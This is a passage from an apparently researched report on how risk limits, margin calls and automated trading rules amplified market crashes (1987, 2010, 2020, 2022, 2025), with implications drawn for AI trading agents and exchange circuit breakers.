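In other models, the direction of the effect is less clear. Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006), in *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, found that VaR rules could make stock prices either more or less volatile. Banks that anticipate the rules may even take more risk when volatility is high. In *Value-at-Risk Based Risk Management*, investors with a VaR limit often hold more risky assets than investors without one, and lose more when losses occur, because the limit restricts how often large losses may happen but not their size. Even in that model, investors with the limit amplify volatility in falling markets.

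Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, examined whether real firms behave this way, using the accounts of eight large US banks and brokers. They measure leverage as total assets divided by equity, the firm's own money. If a firm keeps its equity equal to its VaR, its leverage is 1 divided by its VaR per dollar of assets, so a rise in VaR from 4 to 8 cents per dollar cuts leverage from 25 to 12.5. The data are roughly consistent with this rule. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, average leverage fell by more than five of its pre-crisis standard deviations, while the ratio of VaR to equity barely moved.

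Leverage followed the rule less closely over the whole period. Using 185 quarterly observations from the five big investment banks, Adrian and Shin estimated that leverage fell by 0.38% to 0.48% for each 1% rise in VaR per dollar of assets, while the rule predicts a 1% fall. On these estimates, leverage falls by about a quarter when measured risk doubles, instead of by half. During the crisis, annual changes were close to the predicted one-for-one ratio.

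These are correlations, and lenders were also demanding more collateral at the time. In late 2008 the US government also put capital into several of these banks, which lowers leverage without any asset sales. Still, the accounts make it hard to dismiss the simulated results as an artefact of the models.

### When the lender sets the limit

A trader who borrows must also stay within the lender's limit. Say a dealer has $10 million of its own and must put up a 10% margin, meaning it funds a tenth of each position itself. It can hold $100 million of bonds. If prices fall 3%, the dealer loses $3 million, and the remaining $7 million supports only $70 million of bonds, so it has to sell $27 million of the $97 million it still holds. If the lender also raises the margin to 15%, the same $7 million supports about $47 million, and the dealer has to sell about $50 million.

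In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen call the feedback from losses a loss spiral and the feedback from rising margins a margin spiral. In October 1987, the margin on one contract tracking the S&P 500 share index rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

In their model, the margin spiral depends on how lenders interpret the falling price. If lenders know that buyers are only temporarily scarce, a low price makes the position safer, since the price will probably recover, and margins can fall. If they can't distinguish a shortage of buyers from bad news, they take the fall as a sign of more volatility and raise margins. Neither spiral starts while dealers have so much capital that they run no risk of reaching their limits. Once dealers are close to those limits, a small further loss can make liquidity disappear suddenly.

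#### March 2020

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic tested these mechanisms on a large scale. Much of the evidence comes from clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract and collect two kinds of margin. Each day, they collect variation margin from traders whose positions lost value and pass it to those whose positions gained. Initial margin is a deposit against future losses, and it usually rises with volatility.

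Three international regulatory bodies (the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO) surveyed clearing houses and their users for the *Review of margining practices* (2022). The review found that daily calls for variation margin rose from about $25 billion in February 2020 to $140 billion on 9 March. Initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion, or 40%, from the end of February to mid-March. Initial margin arguably drained more cash relative to its size, because clearing houses keep it, while they pass variation margin on to other traders.

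To find out why initial margin rose, the regulators asked clearing houses to recalculate it for the portfolios of early March, as if nobody had traded since. The requirements on these unchanged portfolios rose about as much as the real ones, so volatility and the margin formulas caused most of the increase, and new trading caused less of it.

The review found much less evidence of a selling cascade. Clients sold more assets to pay for margin, but they generally avoided fire sales, partly because central banks supported the markets. More than half of the surveyed clients reported no significant increase in the cash they needed for margin. The Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO also say that margin calls were not the main cause of that month's scramble for cash. The outcome could have been much worse without central bank support, so the episode is stronger evidence that margin calls are procyclical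 than it is that markets can cope with them.

#### UK pension funds in September 2022

The UK crisis came closer to a complete feedback loop. Pension schemes owe payments decades ahead, and the present cost of those payments rises when interest rates fall. Many schemes protected themselves with liability-driven investment (LDI), which means holding long-dated UK government bonds (gilts), often bought with borrowed money. Gilts gain value when rates fall, which offsets the higher cost of the pensions.

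When rates rise, gilts lose value and the lenders want more collateral. Take a fund that holds £300 million of gilts, bought with £100 million of its clients' money and £200 million of debt. If gilt prices fall 20%, the gilts are worth £240 million, so the clients' share is only £40 million and leverage has doubled from 3 to 6. To return to 3, the fund must either raise £40 million from its clients or sell £120 million of gilts, half of what it has left.

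On 23 September 2022, the UK government announced large tax cuts to be financed mostly by borrowing, and gilt prices fell sharply. According to the Bank of England, the rise in 30-year gilt yields over four days was more than twice as large as any since 2000. LDI funds sold gilts to meet collateral calls, which lowered prices further and led to more calls. Higher rates had made many pension schemes healthier, because their promises now cost less. But the schemes often needed days to sell other assets and send the money, and their funds' lenders would not wait.

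On 28 September, the Bank offered to buy long-dated gilts. It was initially ready to buy up to £65 billion and had bought £19.3 billion when it stopped on 14 October. The intervention ended the loop because the Bank had no risk limit and enough money to wait. Bank staff later estimated that forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall in gilt prices, which would mean a loop gain of at least 0.5, compared with 0.06 in Kohli's simulated market.

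### The case for limits that bind

Markets would not necessarily be safer without such limits. A limit offers no protection if it never forces anyone to sell, and a firm that keeps a position it can't afford may later default on its lenders, who may then default on theirs.

In *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk*, Daníelsson and Zigrand (2007) model investors who ignore the danger their combined borrowing creates, because each is too small to affect the whole economy. If companies suddenly need cash from their shareholders and too many shares belong to investors who have already borrowed heavily, the companies can't raise enough and production collapses. A value-at-risk (VaR) limit makes this less likely because it keeps some investors from building up huge borrowed positions.

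In the same model, the VaR limits that provide this protection also make prices more volatile, reduce liquidity and make different assets fall together. If every investor has a limit, the market may not clear. After a large enough sale, all potential buyers have reached their limits and can't buy more, however cheap the assets become.

A single lender has an even stronger reason to act on a limit quickly. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give the example of Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 after borrowing from several banks. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively. No bank that remembers this will want a slow limit, even if all banks would be better off with slower limits.

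### Floors, buffers and slower adjustment

Regulators have mostly tried to make margin rise less steeply. One tool is a floor, which stops margin from getting too low in calm periods. Another is a buffer, an extra amount that a clearing house collects in calm periods and lets traders use up in stress. A third is slower adjustment, which gives recent days less weight in the volatility estimate.

Suppose that margin is proportional to estimated volatility and a position requires $100 million on a calm day. The 5% fall from the earlier example then has these effects:

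| Margin rule | Before | After | Extra cash needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay factor 0.94, no tool | $100m | $156m | $56m |
| With a floor of $130m | $130m | $156m | $26m |
| With a 25% buffer | $125m | $156m | $31m |
| Decay factor 0.99 | $100m | $111m | $11m |

The floor and the buffer reduce the sudden demand by making the position more expensive all year. Slower adjustment also has a drawback, because a $111 million deposit is much too small if volatility really has risen to 1.56%.

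March 2020 tested this last trade-off. Banks that trade derivatives directly with each other, without a clearing house, mostly use a standard margin formula designed to respond slowly. The formula avoided a procyclical margin call that month but left the banks less protected. The deposits that regulation requires for such trades barely changed, averaging $47.5 billion a day in February and $50.7 billion in March. But among the surveyed banks and brokers, the share of cases in which a one-day price move exceeded the deposit rose from under 1% to over 5%, and the average excess rose from under $5 million to over $100 million.

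The evidence from clearing houses is more encouraging. Most of them used at least one tool of this kind, and margins generally rose by less than the volatility of the underlying assets. Overall, how much a clearing house's margins rose had no clear relationship to how often losses exceeded them. This suggests that margins don't always have to rise quickly to cover losses, and a clearing house that starts with high margins may not need a rapid increase. However, some of the largest clearing houses raised requirements by more than 50% in five days. It's hard to say how much the tools helped, because clearing houses with different tools also handled different products.

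More recent work has focused on making margin calls easier to predict. In the 2020 survey, only 46% of banks and brokers said they could estimate a clearing house's call before it arrived. IOSCO (2025), the international body of securities regulators, joined the other two bodies in announcing final reports meant to make margin requirements more transparent and predictable. A firm that can predict a call can set cash aside for it, which makes forced sales less likely. But predicting a call doesn't make it smaller, and firms that haven't prepared still need the cash on the same day.

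The Bank of England's financial policy committee recommended in 2023 that LDI funds be able to withstand, at a minimum, a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. This buffer works only if a fund may run it down in a crisis. If the fund has to sell gilts as soon as the buffer drops below the required size, the rule just adds another threshold that triggers sales.

### Agents whose owners have not borrowed

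The volatility arithmetic applies unchanged to AI agents. An agent that trades with borrowed money is in much the same position as the dealer or the LDI fund, but many agents manage savings for ordinary people who owe nothing on their investments.

An unleveraged client with $10,000 in an index fund has $7,000 left after a 30% fall. No lender can demand more collateral, and the client's loss doesn't bring down anybody else. A bank with leverage of 25 loses all its equity if its assets fall 4%. The best argument for strict limits, that they prevent failures from spreading, is therefore much weaker for the unleveraged client. Such a client may still want less risk, perhaps because they retire next year, but can usually take a few weeks to sell.

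Slower guardrails therefore suit these agents better than they suit clearing houses. After the 5% fall, the agent in the earlier example would sell about 10% of its holdings with a decay factor of 0.99, compared with 36% with a factor of 0.94. The client would carry more risk in the following days, but no lender would be left with too little collateral.

Although the client doesn't have to sell, an agent left on its default volatility target will sell in a crisis much as a leveraged bank does, only faster. In Adrian and Shin's data, the banks' reported VaR per dollar of assets peaked six months after option-implied volatility did, because the banks calculated VaR from a long window of past data. An agent that estimates volatility with a decay factor of 0.94 reacts the same day.

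Unleveraged savers are also among those who could buy when leveraged firms have to sell. In Daníelsson and Zigrand's model, investors without VaR limits can take on risk that constrained investors are no longer allowed to hold. If unleveraged savers hand their money to agents with volatility targets, the market gains sellers and loses possible buyers. But Danielsson points out that an AI system stabilises the market if it stays in during a crisis, and perhaps buys. A bank's system may have to leave the market for the bank to survive, whereas an unleveraged saver's agent usually has no need to leave unless someone has programmed it to.

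## Three crashes in which automatic rules fired together

In October 1987, some of America's largest investors followed formulas that required them to sell as share prices fell. On 6 May 2010, many automated trading systems stopped trading because prices had moved too far. In October 2025, crypto exchanges automatically closed customers' positions. None of these rules needed an AI model, but the guardrails around an AI agent could also force it to sell, stop it from trading or close its positions.

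### October 1987: rules that sell

The 1987 formulas were called portfolio insurance. A pension fund that wanted to own shares but limit its losses hired an adviser, whose computer model calculated how much of the fund to hold in shares and how much in cash at each market level. The fund then sold shares as prices fell and bought them as prices rose. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for the White House, a typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall.

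By October 1987, portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, after more than quadrupling that year. It also encouraged risk-taking. Pension managers who adopted it typically put more money into shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

Most advisers sold stock index futures instead of the shares themselves, because futures were faster and cheaper to trade. These are contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500. When this selling pushed futures below the price of the underlying shares, other firms bought the futures and sold the shares, a trade called index arbitrage. This spread the fall in prices from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

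#### From Wednesday to Tuesday

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, after an unexpectedly large trade deficit and a proposal in Congress to end tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday's close, the market was down about 10%. The formulas required sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see the backlog and sold ahead of it, hoping to buy back at lower prices, much as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's account of predatory trading.

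On Monday 19 October, the insurers sold futures worth about $4 billion and shares worth about $1.7 billion. Three insurers sold $2.8 billion of the futures. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% and S&P 500 futures fell 29%.

The Task Force puts the insurers' share of that day's futures trading at over 40%. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, which uses the futures regulator's records of large traders, puts portfolio insurance strategies at 12% to 24% of sales. Most of the gap is probably because the Task Force leaves out the exchange's own market makers, who buy and sell all day. With their trades included, the insurers' 34,446 contracts were about 21% of the 162,022 traded.

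On Tuesday morning, prices rose and then collapsed again. Futures fell 27% between 10:00 and 12:15, when the Chicago exchange suspended trading in them. The halt cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. After futures reopened, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The Task Force credited the eventual turnaround to a series of share buybacks announced by large companies. By the evening, the promised buybacks totaled more than $6 billion.

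The market rose while the halt kept the insurers from selling and fell when they were able to sell, which suggests that their selling helped push prices down. But the halt also removed the very low futures price that had been frightening buyers of shares, so we can't attribute the rally to the missing sales alone.

#### Were the sales too small?

Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, objected in 1988 that users of the strategy had sold only 0.2% of the US stock market on 19 October 1987. They asked how such a small share of sales could lower prices by 20%.

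Leland later helped develop an answer in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990), which models investors who learn from prices. Suppose a share drops from $100 to $95. An investor who knows that a formula did the selling still values the share at $100 and sees a $5 bargain. An investor who suspects bad news might value it at $96, see only a $1 bargain, and buy much less. If each fall in price makes investors more pessimistic, too few of them buy, and a little extra selling can make the price drop suddenly to a much lower level.

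In the model from *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, prices can fall 30% if 5% of the market is insured and nobody else knows it. If everyone is fully informed, the fall is about 1%. In 1987, roughly 2% to 4% of the US market was insured, depending on which stocks one counts.

The same article cites the economist Merton Miller's suggestion that announcing the insurers' sales in advance might have brought buyers in sooner. That follows from the model, but the real market was only partly informed. Some traders knew about the backlog and sold ahead of the insurers, which made the fall worse.

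Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, answer the objection differently. (Kyle had worked on the Task Force's staff.) They argue that economists underestimate price impact in the market as a whole because they extrapolate wrongly from single stocks. In their theory, the price change from selling a quantity Q is proportional to

σ × (P × V × σ)^(1/3) × Q/V,

where P is the price, V is normal daily volume and σ is daily volatility. The middle term makes a given fraction of daily volume move prices more in a busier market. Selling 25% of a day's volume lowers the price of a fairly small S&P 500 stock by about 1.25%. Selling 25% of a day's volume in the entire US market lowers prices by about 9.4%, even though the market is less volatile than the stock. The reasoning is that traders place new bets about once a second in the whole market and once every four minutes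 in the single stock. A quarter of a day's volume is therefore a far larger bet, compared with the others, in the whole market.

During the crash, insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares, about 67% of a normal day's combined volume. The formula predicts that sales of this size would lower prices by about 17%, and prices actually fell 32%. If the prediction is right, the insurers' sales caused about half of the fall. That implies a loop gain of about 0.5, similar to the Bank of England's estimate for gilts in 2022.

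The square-root rule, by contrast, gives a fall of only 1.1%, which is daily volatility of 1.35% multiplied by the square root of 0.67. Kyle and Obizhaeva point out that such rules make crashes especially hard to explain, so Kohli's main model, which uses a square-root rule, may understate cascades like the one in 1987.

Their own formula deserves only moderate trust. They calibrated it on ordinary institutional orders from 2001 to 2005, then applied it to five crashes. For January 2008, when Société Générale sold off a rogue trader's positions, it predicts a fall of 10.8%, close to the actual 9.4%. It predicts nearly twice the actual fall for 1929 and about an eighth of the actual fall for May 2010.

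Still, the formula suggests that the insurers' slowness to sell was important in 1987. The $12 billion of sales that their models required after the first 10% fall would have lowered prices by about another 15%, a loop gain of about 1.5. The insurers sold less than that and fell far behind their models, which required $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over the whole episode. An AI agent with a stop-loss or volatility target in code has no such backlog unless someone programs a delay.

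The crash of 1929 also suggests that slower selling does less damage. In its worst week, investors who had bought shares on credit had to sell shares worth about 1% of US GDP, while the insurers of 1987 sold about 0.28%. Yet prices fell 25% in 1929, less than in 1987. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest several reasons. New York bankers raised about $750 million to buy shares, and some brokers cut the margin they required from 40% to 20%, which let the brokers spread forced sales over five weeks. But markets in 1929 differed in many other ways, and Kyle and Obizhaeva call this part of their discussion speculative.

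#### Markets without portfolio insurance

A stronger objection is that the crash was worldwide, while portfolio insurance was mostly American. In *The International Crash of October 1987*, Roll (1988) compared 23 stock markets and found that 19 of them fell by more than 20% that month. The US had the fifth smallest fall, measured in local currencies. Several Asian markets began to fall steeply on 19 October before New York had opened. Countries with computer-directed trading had somewhat smaller falls on average, although several such differences disappeared when Roll considered the features of each market together. The best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly its market had followed world prices before the crash.

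Kyle and Obizhaeva reply that markets are connected, so heavy selling in one lowers prices in others. The timing doesn't rule this out, because US insurers had already been selling for three days when the Asian markets fell on 19 October. But if selling in New York and Chicago was the main cause, it is odd that 18 other markets fell further than the American one.

So it seems unlikely that portfolio insurance was necessary for a worldwide crash. Roll's comparison gives much less evidence about whether it deepened the American fall, since the US market might have fallen even less without it.

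If mechanical selling had pushed prices far below what investors thought shares were worth, prices should have rebounded once the selling stopped. The Dow had lost about 770 points by Monday's close, and it regained only between a fifth and a third of that loss, later settling between 1,900 and 2,000.

Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992), in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, offer one reason why. Portfolio insurers buy when prices rise, and other investors may have mistaken this for buying based on good news, which pushed prices too high. When investors learned how much of the buying had been mechanical, they lowered their estimates of what shares were worth. On this account, portfolio insurance caused part of the lasting fall by inflating prices beforehand. AI agents with volatility targets could inflate prices in the same way during a long calm period,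 since they too buy more without new information about companies.

Rubinstein explains in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (1988) that portfolio insurance relied on low trading costs and on prices that move without sudden jumps, and neither condition held in the crash. Most programs kept their clients above the guaranteed minimum, but many did worse than planned, and cautious programs probably beat aggressive ones.

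### 6 May 2010: rules that withdraw

The Flash Crash of 2010 took minutes instead of days. It began with a large sale, but much of the damage came from automated systems that stopped trading. The main official account is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures.

#### From 2:32 to 2:51 in the afternoon

Share prices were already down 3% that day, amid rumours that Greece would default. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an algorithm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (small S&P 500 futures) to hedge an investor's shareholdings. The contracts represented about $4.4 billion of shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the algorithm was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

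That instruction contained a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next. If frightened traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though no new buyers had arrived. The limit was meant to keep the order small relative to the market, but it was based on trading volume, which can rise in a panic while liquidity disappears.

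By 2:45, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. All investors reducing their holdings had together sold about 80,000, net of purchases, while those adding to theirs had bought only about 50,000. Traders who normally hold positions only briefly bought the remaining 30,000. In about four and a half minutes, the E-mini fell 5% and SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell 6%. Waiting orders to buy SPY were down to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's level.

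In the last part of the fall, the E-mini dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second as several traders sold 1,100 contracts, according to US Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), the head of the company that runs the Chicago futures exchange. The gap between the best bid and ask, normally a quarter of a point, briefly reached 6.5 points.

At 2:45:28, with the E-mini at its lowest price of the day, the exchange's "stop logic" paused trading in it for five seconds. The exchange built this function to keep stop-loss orders from triggering each other when there are too few orders in the book, according to IFM (2011), a futures-industry training body. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Buyers then returned, and the E-mini regained about 5% over the next ten minutes.

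#### Buyers disappear from single stocks

Individual stocks had a separate problem. Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned from the Flash Crash* notes that regulators found many trading firms had built pauses into their own systems, triggered by various combinations of market signals. Such a pause protects a firm from trading on bad data or building up a position it can't afford. But many of these firms supplied the standing offers that filled the order book, so when they paused, other investors lost the buyers they relied on.

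Suppose ten firms each offer to buy 500 shares of a company at about $40. One also keeps a stub quote, a placeholder bid at one cent that nobody expects to be used. An investor who sends an order to sell 1,000 shares at the best available price gets about $40 a share. If all ten firms pause their $40 bids, the same order sells at one cent a share, even though the investor didn't sell more than usual and no stop-loss fired.

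Something similar happened in many stocks. FOW reports that more than 20,000 orders were filled at prices over 60% away from those at 2:40. None of the market-wide circuit breakers introduced after 1987 fired.

The firms' pauses didn't all use the same signals, but this made little difference because the move was large enough to cross very different thresholds. The firms also shared a worry that exchanges might later cancel trades made at absurd prices. A firm that bought a stock at $5 and sold it elsewhere at $30 could lose the purchase but still have to honour the sale. Benzinga quotes the regulators' finding that this uncertainty can make firms less willing to provide liquidity.

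#### What did the fast traders do?

In a June 2010 survey of US financial advisers, over 80% said that reliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading was the main cause of the volatility on 6 May. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko and co-authors, checked this for the futures market using the exchange's records of each trader's orders and trades. It concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within very short periods, did not cause the crash. On 6 May they traded as they had on the three previous days, with high volumes and small inventories.

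That means they did not start the crash, but they may still have contributed to it. A firm that never holds more than a few thousand contracts can keep buying only if it soon sells to someone else. On a normal day, an investor with a longer horizon soon buys the contracts. On 6 May, there were 30,000 more contracts for sale than such investors wanted. A position limit can therefore remove a buyer from a falling market without any change in the trader's behaviour, much like the 300-share cap in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

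#### Why did prices turn?

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credits the five-second pause with letting traders supply the liquidity that ended the fall. It has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it, since the price turned straight after the pause. The large seller's algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts left at 2:45 and sold them all by 2:51, faster than before, while prices were rising. This also supports CME's explanation, because it shows that a halt in the original selling did not end the fall.

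Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest another explanation for the rebound. Traders who see extremely rapid selling assume that terrible news is coming, so the price drops at once. When no news comes, the price recovers even if the selling continues. Their formula predicts that selling the order at a normal pace would have lowered prices by about 0.6%, but the actual fall was 5.1%. The algorithm took about 20 minutes, while two orders of similar size in earlier months had taken five and six hours. If price impact rises in proportion to speed, the predicted fall is about 9%. Speed could therefore account for the whole crash, though a range from 0.6% to 9% is too wide to be a strong test of the theory.

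The two explanations are compatible. Five seconds is a long time for trading software, and may have been enough for it to detect that no bad news had arrived. But we can't tell from one pause how much this contributed.

### 10 and 11 October 2025: rules that the exchange imposes

Most of the leverage in the 2025 crash was in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that traders post margin instead of paying the full value, and that regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the coin's. Every "long" position, which profits when the price rises, is matched by an equal "short" position, which profits when it falls.

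The exchange has to make sure that losers can pay winners. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a trader who puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 long position loses the full $1,000 once the price falls 10%. Exchanges therefore liquidate positions before that point. If the exchange requires a trader's remaining money to be at least 2% of the position's current value, this position would be liquidated after a fall of about 8.2%. If the trader had put up only $500, it would be liquidated after a fall of about 3.1%.

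Thousands of traders who bought at similar prices with ten times leverage have nearly the same liquidation threshold. On Hyperliquid, one of the exchanges involved, the liquidation rules and the exchange's records are public. In principle, both patient buyers and predatory traders can see the prices at which forced sales will happen.

#### When nobody will buy the position

A liquidation usually needs a buyer. If the price drops too fast, the exchange may be unable to sell the position before the trader's money runs out. It can then use auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable positions on the other side of the market.

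A long trader buys at $100 with $10 of margin, and a short trader sells at $100. The price suddenly drops to $85. The exchange owes the short trader $15 but can take only $10 from the long trader. In a simple version of auto-deleveraging, the exchange closes both positions at $90. The short trader keeps a profit of $10 instead of $15, and the exchange stays solvent.

The exchange matches the two positions with each other and sends no sell order to the market, so this step doesn't push the price down any further. But it hurts traders who made no mistake, some of whom hold the short position only as a hedge. A trader who owns $1 million of bitcoin and is short $1 million of bitcoin futures has almost no exposure to bitcoin's price. If the exchange closes the short position, the trader is exposed to the full million in a falling market and has a good reason to sell the coins. An AI agent with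 a limit on its net exposure might do so automatically, which could start another chain of selling.

#### What happened in October

A surprise announcement of large US tariffs on Chinese imports triggered the crash. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the cascade to 20:50 UTC on 10 October. According to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, the most ever in crypto, and bitcoin fell to 18% below its record high.

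Hyperliquid's auto-deleveraging was concentrated between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reconstructs three waves in those five minutes. The exchange closed $177 million of positions in the first wave, mainly in smaller coins, $93 million in the second, and $387 million in the third, mostly in large coins such as bitcoin and ether. The three waves made up about a third of the $2.05 billion that Hyperliquid auto-deleveraged that day. These sums are the face value of the positions, and traders' losses were smaller. Contemporary reports also described auto-deleveraging on other large exchanges, including Binance.

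The $19 billion total is hard to check. In the trade log used by *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, each liquidation appears on both sides of a trade, so a careless count includes it twice. Binance has stopped publishing data on individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) infers the forced selling there from daily totals and changes in the number of open contracts.

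#### Did the liquidations cause the crash?

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* describes October's liquidations as "subcritical branching", meaning that each liquidation caused, on average, less than one more. This resembles a loop gain below 1, though it counts liquidations instead of price changes. If that is right, even the largest crypto cascade on record didn't sustain itself, and the liquidations amplified the large shock of the tariff news. The measurement rests on one crash because the trade log begins only in May 2025.

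The same study compares seven crypto crashes. It labels the October 2025 crash as externally triggered because prices beforehand didn't show the pattern that often precedes a sudden change in an unstable system. Prices did show that pattern before the April 2025 crash, which also followed a tariff announcement. The label therefore describes how prices behaved before the crash and doesn't establish what caused it.

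Prices on individual exchanges may also have played a part. *Where does the criticality live?* calls October 2025 a "collateral-depeg cascade". A token depegs when it trades below the fixed value it is meant to hold, usually one dollar. Suppose a trader backs a $10,000 bitcoin position with 1,000 such tokens, and the exchange requires at least $500 to be left after losses. Bitcoin falls 4%, a loss of $400. With the token at $1, the trader has $600 left and keeps the position. If the token drops to $0.80 on this exchange alone, the trader has $400 left and the exchange liquidates the position, even though the token still trades at $1 elsewhere. If the exchange also sells the tokens, their local price drops further and more accounts fail.

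Without detailed liquidation records, outsiders can't tell how much of the forced selling happened this way. The mechanism still matters to anyone who builds agents, because two agents with the same limit and the same coins could have very different outcomes if their exchanges value the collateral differently. But all the agents on one exchange use its price as an input, even if their strategies are completely different.

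### How the three crashes compare

| | October 1987 | 6 May 2010 | 10–11 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Trade figures and a tax proposal | One large futures sale on a nervous day | Tariff announcement |
| What the rules did | Sold futures and shares | Paused trading and withdrew bids | Sold customers' positions, then closed those of winners |
| Size | 21% of Monday's futures trading, or over 40% without market makers | Initial sale of about 1.5% of a day's trading in futures and shares; withdrawn bids not fully measured | Over $19 billion liquidated; share of trading unclear |
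| Speed | Five trading days | Minutes | Hours, with the main auto-deleveraging on Hyperliquid in five minutes |
| What ended the fall | Share buybacks, after a promise of central bank support and a futures halt | Probably the five-second pause, which let buyers return | Not established |

The amount of selling is a poor predictor of the damage. In 2010, after a sell order equal to about 1.5% of a day's trading, other traders' systems withdrew from the market, causing the index to fall 5% and single stocks to trade at absurd prices. A survey of AI agents that counted only stop-losses would miss the risk of agents withdrawing.

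The speed of a crash affects which interventions are possible. In 1987, companies had time to announce buybacks, and the Federal Reserve had time to promise support before the market opened on Tuesday. In May 2010, the crash was over before a committee could have met, and the intervention that seems to have worked came from an automatic rule.

All three cases are crashes. They leave out days when many limits fired together without doing harm, so they can't be used to estimate how often correlated triggers lead to disaster. If limits fired together on 200 days, three crashes would put the risk on such a day at 1.5%, but if they fired together on only five days, the same three crashes would put it at 60%.

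The sources describe a few harmless or less harmful episodes. The two earlier futures orders about as large as the one in 2010 took hours to execute and didn't cause a flash crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva also cite an estimate by Tuzun that leveraged funds that bet on financial stocks came close to a loop gain of 1 in 2008 and 2009, at which a 1% fall would make them sell enough to cause another 1% fall. But nobody has assembled such episodes into a comparison group in these sources. The three crashes also can't show what would have happened without the rules. Some of the investors who sold by formula in 1987 might have sold by hand, and a crypto exchange that had left every losing position open in 2025 might have been unable to pay the winners.

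## Exchange halts: evidence from rules that stop everyone together

The trading firms that paused on 6 May 2010 each followed their own rules, and investors who needed to sell lost their buyers. An exchange halt is also a guardrail, but it stops buyers and sellers together. US stock exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988 and many other countries followed, so halts provide the best available evidence on what happens when one stopping rule covers a whole market.

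### The US rules

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US stocks and stock options when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. The SEC's public page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* lists the thresholds as 7%, 13% and 20%. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and each of these halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% at any time ends the trading day.

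The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how exchanges have changed the thresholds several times. US exchanges and FINRA wrote it with advisers from large investment and trading firms. The original breaker stopped trading when the Dow lost 250 points, which was about 12% in 1988. The exchanges later raised this to 350 points, but the Dow had grown much faster, so on 27 October 1997 a fall of only 4.54% stopped trading. Prices fell further after trading resumed and reached a second threshold, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were too low.

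An agent with a loss limit in dollars has the same problem. A $500 limit is 5% of a $10,000 account but 2.5% once the account grows to $20,000.

The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds in 1998 and set the lowest at 10%. The market fell about 9% on 6 May 2010 without reaching it, and regulators then approved the current 7% threshold.

A separate rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers single securities. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), it replaced the single-stock pauses that exchanges introduced after the 2010 crash. It blocks trades outside a price band based on prices from the previous five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the original width as 5% on either side for shares of large companies and some funds, and 10% for most other securities.

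Suppose a large company's shares have traded at about $25, so the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest price any seller will accept drops to $23.75, the shares enter a "limit state". Under the LULD Plan, buyers then have 15 seconds to take all the shares offered at that price, unless sellers cancel those offers first. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the shares pauses trading for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five. This rule would have blocked the one-cent trades of 2010.

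### Time for buyers, or a reason to sell early

The main argument for a halt is that it gives buyers time. A pension fund might be glad to buy shares 8% below yesterday's price, but someone has to notice the fall, check for bad news and find the cash. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) cites Greenwald and Stein's 1991 argument that a halt can improve traders' decisions by making more information available to them.

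A halt might also interrupt a run of the kind that Morris and Shin describe, in which traders sell because they expect others to. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, say that circuit breakers are the standard tool against such runs but are poorly understood. The Task Force on the 1987 crash wanted circuit breakers because markets had partly stopped working that October anyway, and it thought a planned, coordinated halt far better than a chaotic one.

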